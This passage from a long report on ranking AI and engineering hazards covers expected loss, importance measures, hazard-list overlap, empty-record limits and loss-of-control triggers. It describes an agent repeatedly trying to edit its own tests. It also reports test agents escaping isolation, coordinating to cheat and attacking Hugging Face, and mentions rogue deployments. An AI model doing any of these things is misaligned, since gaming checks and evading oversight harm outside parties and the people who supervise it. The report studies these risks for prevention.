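| 10 million home-hours | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| **Expected home-hours per year** | **47,500** | **29,800** | **29,500** |

The projects are almost equal in expected loss, but their curves cross because independent checks prevent more small and medium losses, while verified bulletins prevent more very large ones. Neither curve is lower at every loss size, so the company has to decide how much it cares about the largest losses.

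An external limit could determine whether the company must verify the bulletins. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which regulators compare risk model results with limits set in advance. If a regulator allowed a loss of 10 million home-hours no more than once in 1,000 years, the company would have to verify the bulletins, whatever the averages were.

### Importance measures

The company also needs to know which safeguards to improve or protect. It can find out by using importance measures to rank the basic events in a fault tree. One common measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the share of the total probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing the event. Another, risk achievement worth, is the factor by which the total probability would increase if the event were certain to happen.

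If the checks are independent, the lasting outage's two minimal cut sets have probabilities of 1 in a million per change (both checks miss the problem) and 0.5 in a million (exemption). The tests appear only in the more probable set, so their share of the total is 1 / 1.5, or 67%. If the tests missed everything, the total would rise sevenfold, from 1.5 to 10.5 in a million.

| Basic event | Share, independent checks | Multiplier, independent checks | Share, shared explanation | Multiplier, shared explanation |
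|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Reversal fails | 100% | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Tests miss it | 67% | 7 | 89% | 2.3 |
| Reviewer misses it | 67% | 3.7 | 89% | 1.2 |
| Exemption | 33% | 34 | 11% | 11 |

Exemptions rank very differently on the two measures. They account for a small share because only one change in a hundred is exempt. But with independent checks, lasting outages would become 34 times as frequent if managers exempted every change. The company would gain only moderately from abolishing exemptions but has a strong reason to stop them from spreading.

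The reviewer adds much less protection when both checks rely on the agent's explanation. Losing the reviewer would then raise the risk by only about 22%, because the reviewer already misses most of what the tests miss. If the checks were independent, losing the reviewer would multiply the risk by 3.7. A perfect reviewer could still prevent 89% of the risk, but to move in that direction, the company would need to change what the reviewer reads.

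Ranking risks does not rank the actions that would reduce them. Cox concluded that a risk matrix's categories are an unsound basis for allocating resources, because the best use of money depends on how much each action reduces the risk and what it costs. For instance, monthly drills would prevent more than 90% of lasting outages, while a second reviewer who read the same explanation would cost a salary and prevent very few.

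### Extra weight for extreme losses

In a ranking by expected loss, a 1-in-500 chance of losing 10 million home-hours of power counts the same as a certain loss of 20,000. But there are good reasons to think the rare disaster is worse. A 20-hour outage will outlast a hospital's eight-hour backup generator. Repair crews may be overwhelmed, and neighbouring companies may have no power to spare.

These reasons are objections to using home-hours as the unit of damage. Home-hours measure harm poorly when the twentieth hour is more dangerous than the first, but the company could correct this by counting deaths separately. If it also gave extreme losses extra weight for the same reason, it would count the danger twice.

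Some people would still give extreme losses more weight after that correction. One way to do this is to raise the damage to a power slightly above 1 before multiplying by the frequency. With a power of 1.2, the forged bulletin's score rises from 1.1 to 2.1 times the lasting outage's score. But the company would then choose to prevent an expected 10,000 home-hours of loss from forged bulletins rather than 15,000 from lasting outages, and customers who suffer lasting outages could reasonably object.

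Wisakanto and colleagues argue that, for a global catastrophe, the size of the harm and a reasoned case that it is plausible should matter more than a precise probability, because even a very small probability can produce a large expected loss. In their matrix, a scenario with at least 500 million deaths gets level 9 at a likelihood of 1 in 10 and level 6 at 1 in 100 million. Even at the lower likelihood, it ranks above a 1-in-10 chance of 20 deaths, which gets level 5.

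That order agrees with expected deaths, which are five for the catastrophe and two for the smaller accident. However, Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people have trouble distinguishing between very low probabilities. The top of the list could therefore depend on a guess that nobody can check. If the true likelihood of the catastrophe were 1 in 10 billion, it would have only 0.05 expected deaths and the order would be wrong.

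A reasonable compromise is to keep a separate list of scenarios above a chosen severity, much as the car industry required attention to every failure with a severity rating of 9 or 10. Analysts could rank that list by how well the evidence supports each step of the scenario and how cheaply the company could block it. They would then still consider catastrophes, but wouldn't rank them above every ordinary accident because of a doubtful probability.

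### How experts rank AI risks

Broad risks to society may have no fault tree or incident record, so researchers ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw the group's anonymous ratings and reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

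The survey covered 24 risk categories. For each category in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The table shows the five highest-ranked risks, assuming governments and companies take no additional measures.

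| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The five means differ by only 0.05 points, so their exact order matters little. The order also depends on the measure. False information ranks near the top by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophic harm is much lower than that of dangerous capabilities.

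The ranking also depends on which safeguards experts assume. When they assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Environmental harm, which is not among the five risks above, then tied at 12% with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues described these efforts only briefly, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

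All the experts could also choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among these concerns and twentieth by severity. The experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes, particularly the probability of catastrophe from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, where there is little precedent.

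The percentages are not reliable forecasts. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and have no record of accurate forecasting. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they were judging a much worse catastrophe, with 800 million deaths in one case. The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and merging the two could change the ranking. The survey is better evidence of which broad risks deserve study than of which one should come first.

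### Choosing a rule and testing the order

The choice of ranking rule should depend on the decision and the available estimates.

| Situation | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Many scenarios, with only scores or rough bands | Sort into a few groups with a matrix or action priorities; do not multiply the scores |
| Usable estimates of frequency and damage | Expected loss |
| Losses of very different sizes, or a limit on large losses | Exceedance curve |
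| One serious outcome with several safeguards | Importance measures |
| Broad risks with little data | Structured expert survey, with the disagreement reported |

Whichever ranking rule they use, analysts should vary the inputs within plausible limits and check whether the ranking changes. In the company's list, the least certain figure is the frequency of the forged bulletin, estimated at 0.002 a year. If the true frequency could be ten times lower or higher, the expected loss could be anywhere between 2,000 and 200,000 home-hours.

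The outages also have uncertain frequencies, because the company may not know how closely the two checks are linked. The expected loss ranges from 6,000 to 18,000 home-hours for lasting outages and from 2,800 to 8,500 for brief ones. Both losses depend on how many harmful changes pass the same checks, so they rise and fall together. Lasting outages have about twice the expected loss of brief ones at either end of the range, so they rank higher even though the ranges overlap. Analysts should therefore change a shared input at the same time in every scenario that contains it, instead of varying each result separately.

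The log message ranks last in all these cases, but the forged bulletin's rank is less certain. If the bulletin's frequency is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and the checks share the explanation, it has the largest expected loss about half the time, the second largest about a sixth of the time, and the third largest otherwise. Its average expected loss over the whole range is then about 43,000 home-hours, more than twice the figure in the original table.

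The company therefore has good reason to treat the forged bulletin as its top risk for now, but it should try to improve the estimate before spending heavily. It could start by sending the agent a forged bulletin in a test environment to see whether the agent files it as genuine.

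## Measuring what an analysis has missed

A ranking covers only the hazards that somebody has listed, so no ranking rule could have put the forged bulletin first if nobody at the electricity company had thought of it. Researchers can't count missing hazards directly, but they can give the same system to two teams, or to analysts using different methods, and compare the lists. The most useful experiments were done in hospitals and on the software in trains, cars and aircraft.

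### Two hospital teams with one method

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares two FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, carried out by separate teams from hospitals in the same English health service trust. The 14 participants came from several professions, and both teams divided the treatment into similar steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The risk priority numbers also differed so much that the teams would have tackled different failures first.

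Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that even a single team can rank failures differently depending on whether its members average their separate scores or agree on scores through discussion.

### Comparing methods

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each method had its own team of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One team spent two hours on a structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong. The other spent five and a half hours on a health care version of FMEA.

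| | SWIFT team | FMEA team |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ because one team sometimes split a risk that the other listed as a single item. Only the SWIFT team noted that staff might fail to enter an appointment in the administration system, and only the FMEA team noted that the clinic could lose track of patients who missed one. Some of the unmatched risks were serious. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA team gave its highest rating and marked for further analysis, none had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all.

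Most of these differences may come from the people involved rather than the methods. About a third of each list matched the other, which is roughly the overlap between the antibiotic teams, who all used the same method. The FMEA team also had almost three times as long to work.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) reduced this problem by rotating the methods among three groups of seven students. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students listed safety requirements for the software, and the table shows each method's averages.

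| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |

The students listed more requirements with STPA but took longer. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that the total counted a requirement again whenever another group listed it. The shares therefore show which method produced longer lists, but not how much the lists overlapped or which requirements only one method found. A requirement that all three groups missed would not lower any of the shares. Each method had only three results, from students with little experience of safety analysis.

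Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, matched the individual hazards found with each method in a car's collision avoidance system. One researcher applied STPA, and another applied FMEA without reviewing the STPA results. They took about the same time and found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA, of which 30 were distinct. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA entries were broad enough to cover two FMEA entries each.

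The other 11 STPA hazards appeared only on the STPA list, including automatic braking when there was no need to brake. (A diagram in the paper shows nine, apparently because it subtracts all 13 matches from the STPA list.) Eight hazards appeared only on the FMEA list, including a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker imitating a measuring device.

This result conflicts with the claim by STPA's developers that, in many comparisons, STPA found everything older methods found and more. Sulaman and colleagues note that people who helped develop STPA ran the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. STPA did give more detailed causes, and two of the hazards found only with STPA concerned interactions between components, while none of those found only with FMEA did. But each method had only one analyst, so differences between the two people could again explain much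 of the result.

The experiments give stronger support for using more than one method than for choosing any particular one. In practice, many analysts use only one. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, and 49 of them used a single method.

### Tests on AI systems

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how far independent human teams agree when they list hazards for the same AI system. Carlucci and colleagues expected other analysts' lists to differ from theirs but did not test by how much.

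*Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports the closest test, in which four language models, each from a different company, carried out STPA three times on each of three hardware systems. The number of unsafe control actions they identified varied little between runs for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave identical results every time. This is evidence that the software is repeatable, but repeated runs of one model are likely to miss the same hazards.

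The same paper checked whether the entries in one analysis were linked to each other. Each of the 15 hazards was linked to at least one of the 156 unsafe control actions, and each unsafe control action was linked to a hazard. This check can show that an analysis is unfinished, but it cannot detect a hazard that the model never listed.

Until someone runs a test with independent teams, the hospital results are the best available guide. Analysts understand AI agents less well than a clinic's routine, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement about agents.

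### Estimating what both teams missed

Analysts can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two teams at the electricity company work separately. Team A lists 30 hazards, Team B lists 24, and eight are on both lists. Team A therefore found eight of Team B's 24 hazards, or one third. If Team B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, Team A found about a third of the total, so its 30 hazards imply a total of 90:

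N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (30 × 24) / 8 = 90

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared hazards. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 8 = 46 different hazards, so an estimated 44 remain unfound. For the antibiotic teams, the same formula gives a total of about 147 failures, of which they had found 83.

An estimate from only eight shared hazards is very uncertain. Potts and colleagues used a version of the formula, the Chapman method, that corrects for small samples:

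N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the electricity company, this gives an estimated total of 85 hazards, with a 95% range of roughly 50 to 120. Anywhere from a few to about 75 could still be unfound.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a match. When two of the researchers first compared the warfarin lists, they agreed only moderately about which risks were the same. They later counted each partial match as half a match and estimated a total of 190 risks, of which the teams had found about 110. Counting partial matches as full would lower the estimate to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 260. The electricity company should therefore write down its matching rule before anyone compares the lists.

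### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the other list. Shared prompts break this assumption. Suppose there are 90 hazards, and a prepared list from the company leads both teams to add the same six. Team A now has 36, Team B has 30, and they share 14. The estimated total falls to 36 × 30 / 14, or about 77. The teams have found 52 hazards, so 38 remain, but subtracting 52 from the estimated total gives only 25.

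Shared training can have a larger effect. Suppose there are 150 hazards, but 60 of them concern work on power lines and both teams consist entirely of programmers who would never think of those 60. The teams could still produce lists of 30 and 24 hazards with eight in common. The estimate would still be 90, because the formula in effect estimates only how many hazards people like these could find. It would imply that 44 hazards remained unfound, when the actual number would be 104.

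Something similar probably happened in the warfarin study. Both teams had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, which left out anything beyond the service's direct control. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither team mentioned safe needle handling, although the clinic takes blood samples. The true total may therefore be well above 190.

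The estimate can also be too high if the company divides the work so that the teams find few of the same hazards, for example if one team studies only the software and the other only the control room.

To get a useful estimate, the company should have both teams analyse the whole system, but choose people with different backgrounds, use separate facilitators, and withhold prepared lists until the teams have finished. Two copies of the same language model would not count as independent teams. Using two teams is feasible for an ordinary organisation. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) describes a two-month FMEA by two independent teams of pharmacists at a Sri Lankan hospital.

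### Checking the list against incidents

Shebl and colleagues compared the antibiotic teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. The lists included the types of failure in 13 of them. Of the other nine, seven involved omitted doses and two involved a prescription for the wrong route into the body. The teams had missed only these two types of failure, but they accounted for 41% of the incidents. The incidents came before the analysis, so reading the reports would have filled both gaps.

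The teams also gave much higher severity scores than the staff who reported similar incidents. The teams may have imagined the worst outcome, while the staff knew what had happened to the patient.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a more favourable result from a Google pilot study on the reliability of a service. Two engineers worked on STPA part-time for five months and identified defects. According to Google, finding these in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a modest amount of work, but the cause of an incident is easier to recognise after it has happened.

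A stricter test is to date the list, lock it, and compare it with later incidents. If the electricity company records 20 faults and near misses in the following year, and 15 of them match entries on its list, the list covered 75% of them. But most recorded incidents are frequent faults, so a list could pass this test every year and still omit every rare disaster.

### Testing a risk model against past data

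Analysts can backtest a risk model by comparing its numerical predictions with past events. The company's event tree predicts about 0.3 outages a year if the tests and the reviewer are independent, and about 0.9 if they share the agent's explanation. If the records show three outages in three years, they fit the shared explanation better, because three or more would occur about 50% of the time in that case and about 6% of the time with independent checks. The test would be circular if the company had used the same three years to set the probabilities in the tree.

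Backtesting is much less informative about lasting outages. The chance of having none in three years is 96% with independent checks and 87% with the shared explanation, so three years without one would hardly help the company choose between the two versions.

Actuaries can check a flood risk model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that catastrophic AI risks have no such record. The 22 experts at their workshop suggested several partial checks but did not resolve this problem.

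Analysts can test whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the estimates. They can also keep a register of every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it, so that they know what to revisit when new information arrives. The electricity company's register would include the assumption that the reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes. These checks can expose a fragile or outdated model, but a model that left out the forged bulletin could still pass them.

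Jackson and colleagues find no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. They consider coverage incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts already have lists of attack techniques, and they identify methods for assessing coverage as a research priority.

### Outside review

Outside reviewers can notice gaps if they take the time to look. Shebl and colleagues contacted 56 health care professionals who had not taken part in the antibiotic analysis, but only three sent comments. One pointed out that the teams had missed important failures, such as not checking for allergies and not recording a patient's weight and age.

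The electricity company could pay a reviewer and measure how thorough the review is by removing five known hazards from the list before sending it out. If the reviewer notices three of the five and adds six new hazards, the reviewer's success rate is about 60%. The six new hazards are then about 60% of those the original team missed, so the team missed about ten, and about four are still unidentified. This is capture-recapture again, and the estimate will be too low if the removed hazards are easier to notice than the ones the team missed.

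Workshop participants also wanted reviewers to be independent of the organisation they review. They said an organisation should not provide services to a model's developer and later audit it. If the electricity company hired the agent's supplier as its reviewer, for example, the supplier would have a reason to overlook hazards in its own product.

### What to infer from a long list

The length of a hazard list is, by itself, a poor measure of what the analysis has missed. A long list is evidence of effort, and each entry gives the company something to investigate, but the count depends partly on wording, since one team may split a hazard that another lists as a single entry. Length is also a poor guide to how serious the hazards are. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes FMEAs at two hospitals. Staff at one listed 378 possible failures and judged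 18 unacceptable, while staff at the other listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable, though the units may have differed in safety.

An assessor can learn more from how many independent teams worked on a list, and how far they agreed, than from its length. If two teams each list 100 hazards and share only 20, they have found 180 of an estimated 500. If two other teams each list 30 and share 25, they have found 35 of an estimated 36. The shorter lists are much better evidence that few hazards remain unlisted, provided the teams worked independently and covered the whole system.

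## Hazards with no precedent

A hazard is unprecedented if no hazard of its kind has yet caused a recorded incident. Two teams can agree closely about a system and still both miss such a hazard. Some unprecedented hazards are well understood, some are only partly understood, and some are hazards nobody has thought of. Each of these groups calls for a different response.

### Kinds of ignorance

The simplest case is a known kind of event that has not happened yet. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 concerned accidents that had never happened at a reactor, but its engineers could describe them step by step. Similarly, the electricity company can name every failure in the sequence that would cause a lasting outage, although it has never seen them all occur together.

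A second case is a recognised gap in understanding. The company knows that a new model will arrive in June, but not what that model will do if its work keeps failing the tests. The remaining case is a hazard that nobody has conceived. The forged bulletin seemed to be one until a search by system aspect found it, but the idea was new only to the company, since others had already published attacks that used poisoned documents.

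Wisakanto and colleagues allow for this difference in a matrix that separates awareness of a risk from understanding of it.

| Category | Aware of the risk? | Understand it? | Electricity company | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | The reviewer misses a swapped switch command | Measurement and calculation |
| Known unknown | Yes | No | The new model's response to repeated rejection | Scenario models, projections |
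| Unknown known | No | Yes | The forged bulletin, before the search | Monitoring in use, rigorous tests, review of assumptions |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | No example is possible | Exploring failure modes, repeated assessment |

The unknown knowns are the easiest to fix, because somebody already has the information. The hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses could have found them in their own incident reports. The matrix does not record whether an event has ever happened, so an unprecedented hazard can belong in any row.

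ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, makes a similar division for automated driving. Khatun, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* that the standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They consider Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, the most critical. To shrink it, they propose varying the parameters of a known hazardous scenario in a simulation. In one of their examples, a car changes lanes on a straight highway in sunny weather while its camera fails to detect the lane marking. An analyst could vary the weather, the speed and the curve of the road to look for dangerous combinations that nobody had listed.

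Varying the parameters of a simulation could have helped the electricity company discover that two changes, each correct on its own, together kept a switch from closing. If its engineers had already known that a switch that closes late is dangerous, and had simulated many waiting times and intervals between repeated orders, they would have found that the switch never closes when the interval is shorter than the wait. They would not have needed to think of that combination in advance, but they would have had to include both settings in the simulation, because varying parameters cannot reveal a hazard that depends on something the simulation leaves out.

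### What an empty record proves

If an event has not happened in many trials, analysts can calculate an upper limit on its probability. When each trial has a probability *p* of producing the event, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% for 1,000 trials gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The 95% upper limit is about 3 in 1,000. If the true probability were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit.

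After a year of 10,000 changes without a lasting outage, the company's upper limit on the chance of one would be 3 in 10,000 per change, which still allows three lasting outages a year. The fault tree with the shared explanation gave a much lower figure, 4.5 in a million. To support that figure from the record alone, the company would need about 670,000 changes without a lasting outage, which would take 67 years. To show that lasting outages occur less than once in 20,000 years, it would need 60,000 years without one.

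Even these limits assume that the trials are independent. If the company installs one change at 1,000 substations, the installations are closer to one trial than to 1,000, because a fault in the change would affect them all. The upper limit after a single trial is 95%, which excludes almost nothing. The limits also assume that somebody would notice the event. If monitoring would catch only half of the events, the limit after 1,000 trials with no detected event doubles to 6 in 1,000.

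The system also has to stay the same. By June, 5,000 clean changes would put the old model's limit at 6 in 10,000, but the company could apply that limit to a replacement only if it had separate evidence that the two models behave alike. The same problem arises when the model's situation changes, for instance if the company gives it new permissions or runs several copies at once.

A record of outcomes can cover hazards that nobody has listed. If the company has gone ten years without losing more than a million home-hours in one outage, the upper limit on the rate of such outages is 0.3 a year from all causes combined, including unknown ones. This limit is too high to be reassuring, but calculating it doesn't require anyone to identify the causes.

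### When the analysis itself is wrong

Since analysts can't wait 67 years, they calculate small probabilities from a model, and the model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a very low estimate says more about the argument behind it than about the world. An expert who reports a probability of one in a billion is really reporting the probability if the argument is sound. Where *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

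P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose analysts calculate a risk of 1 in a million, there is a 1% chance that their analysis contains a serious error, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. The two parts are then:

- Analysis sound: 0.000001 × 0.99, or about 1 in a million.
- Analysis wrong: 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million.

The total is about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility of error. Making the calculation ten times more precise would hardly change the total, while halving the chance of error would almost halve it.

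Error rates in other fields give a rough idea of how often careful arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. Audits of spreadsheets in real use found error rates of around 88%, which is a concern for companies that keep their fault trees in spreadsheets.

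Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations to find out where it is weak. The electricity company's theory is that safeguards fail at steady rates, which may be inadequate for an agent that searches for ways past them. Its model is the fault tree, which at first treated the tests and the reviewer as independent and left out installer errors. Its calculations are the multiplication and addition. If the theory has a 98% chance of being adequate, the model a 90% chance given an adequate theory, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has an 87% chance of being sound.

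Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, error could make the true risk lower than the estimate just as easily as higher. But when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. Their point matters much less for larger probabilities, and they suggest the correction might change a 10% risk to 10.001%.

Another objection is that analysts can never eliminate the chance of error. They can reduce it with a second, independent argument for the same result. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. In the example above, the total would fall from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. However, two teams with the same training may make the same mistake.

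The main weakness in using the formula is that analysts have to guess the risk if their analysis is flawed. Changing that guess from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would raise the total from 11 to 101 in a million. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop refining an estimate and start checking its assumptions than for producing the estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to scientific experiments and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A one-in-a-billion chance that the analysis is wrong, with a one-in-a-billion risk if it is, would contribute 10⁻¹⁸, which is vastly more than the physicist's figure.

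### Preparing for unfamiliar hazards

Near misses can supply evidence about an event before it happens. Suppose the company makes the tests read-only and then logs 12 blocked attempts by the agent to edit them in a year. If updates mistakenly leave the tests editable 1% of the time, the company should expect 0.12 successful edits a year, or about one every eight years. The rate could be higher if the agent keeps trying until it succeeds.

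This approach works only if staff recognise and record near misses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about loss of control, warned that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in AI products as "glitches". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The company needs these answers because a log of blocked attempts shows that a barrier worked, but not why the agent kept testing it. Ideally, independent researchers would do or at least review the investigations.

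Analogies can help when there are no near misses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials before the launch. It argues that people often have to act on rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Critics may reply that anyone could then block almost any project by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer depends on whether those probabilities are sound, and they come mostly from expert judgement about events with no precedent. The analogy is more useful as a reason to take engineers' warnings seriously than as a way to estimate probabilities.

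Analysts can also extrapolate from an AI system's growing abilities. If the longest task the agent can finish alone has doubled every six months and is now two hours, the trend reaches 16 hours in a year and a half. The company could then ask what the agent could do with 16 hours. An agent that can now only try variants of a change until one passes the tests might have time to work out which kinds of fault the tests never catch. But the trend does not show how the agent will use its abilities, and progress may be uneven. Wisakanto and colleagues treat sudden advances as a known unknown, because assessors can expect them without knowing what form they will take.

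The company can add an allowance to its risk estimate for hazards that remain unlisted. Suppose 15 of last year's 20 incidents matched entries on its hazard list, and a quarter did not. If unlisted hazards also cause a quarter of the total damage, its estimate of 47,500 home-hours a year should rise to about 63,300. This is better than assuming that unlisted hazards cause no harm, but the allowance could be far too low for rare disasters. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an "ample buffer" for unknown unknowns. An estimate from two teams' lists has a similar limitation, because it covers how many hazards are missing but not how severe they are.

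A safety margin can reduce harm even when nobody has identified the cause. Slower installation gives the company more time to stop a fault from spreading, whether the fault came from a misread specification, a forged bulletin or something nobody has considered. This margin fails if the fault stays hidden until the coldest night of the year, because by then every substation will have it. Crews who can work the switches by hand would help in that case too, so the company should keep them in practice even if it cannot predict what emergency will require them.

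### Events that trigger a new assessment

A company should decide in advance which events will make it reconsider its analysis, because after a surprise there is always a temptation to treat it as a one-off. The electricity company might choose these:

| Event | Why it matters | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The old record no longer applies | Return to slow installation and full review |
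| The agent reaches something outside its permissions | A barrier that the analysis relied on has failed | Stop installations and preserve the logs |
| An incident matches nothing on the hazard list | A whole type of hazard may be missing | Search for related hazards before resuming |
| An outsider notices a problem first | The company's monitoring may have missed others | Recheck earlier records that seemed clean |

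The last two rows are the most useful for hazards nobody has thought of, because neither requires the company to know in advance what will go wrong. Somebody also has to act on the triggers. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in risk modelling depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update the models.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes five severity levels to help policymakers decide when to intervene over loss of control. The step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. At level 3 they can, though several warning signs may appear together. At level 4 they may be starting to lose that ability, and the AI may be concealing its actions or working against its safeguards. A company that waits until level 4 to reassess might no longer have the reliable information it needs to do so.

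### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

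The investigation was brief for such a large event. Two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. These limits leave some doubt about the details, but much less about whether the agents under investigation coordinated, because the investigators had more than 70,000 of those agents' messages and files.

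Published analyses had already named several parts of this event. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues listed harmful coordination between AI systems as a failure that would not arise from a single agent's behaviour. Their matrix gives an AI system that exploits its reward in unintended ways as an example of a known known. Another 2025 paper, on groups of language-model agents, listed failures that spread between agents.

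METR itself came closer a few months before the attack. In February and March 2026 it assessed agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to URIBurner's summary of the assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR thought it plausible that such agents could set up a rogue deployment on a small scale, and that they had both a reason and a chance to do so. It did not think they could make one that would hold out against a serious attempt to shut it down. METR based this judgement of what agents could do on access to the companies' most capable internal models.

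Hundreds of agents in a test found each other, worked together to cheat and attacked an outside company for clues. No analysis from before July 2026 appears to have described this scenario or ranked it against others. Wisakanto and colleagues give harmful coordination one line in a long list of assessment challenges, with no sequence of events or estimate of likelihood. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 list of factors in loss of control includes slow feedback and outdated beliefs about an AI, which both fit OpenAI's late discovery, but not groups of agents.

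An entry should count as a successful prediction only if it would have led somebody to take a useful precaution. Fitting a broad category is not enough, because "harmful coordination" would also have matched agents that fixed prices or jammed a telephone network. "Isolated agents may find a way to communicate" meets the standard, because a tester can check the isolation and watch for messages. "Multi-agent failure" is too vague to suggest a precaution, although it could prompt an analyst to write the more specific entry.

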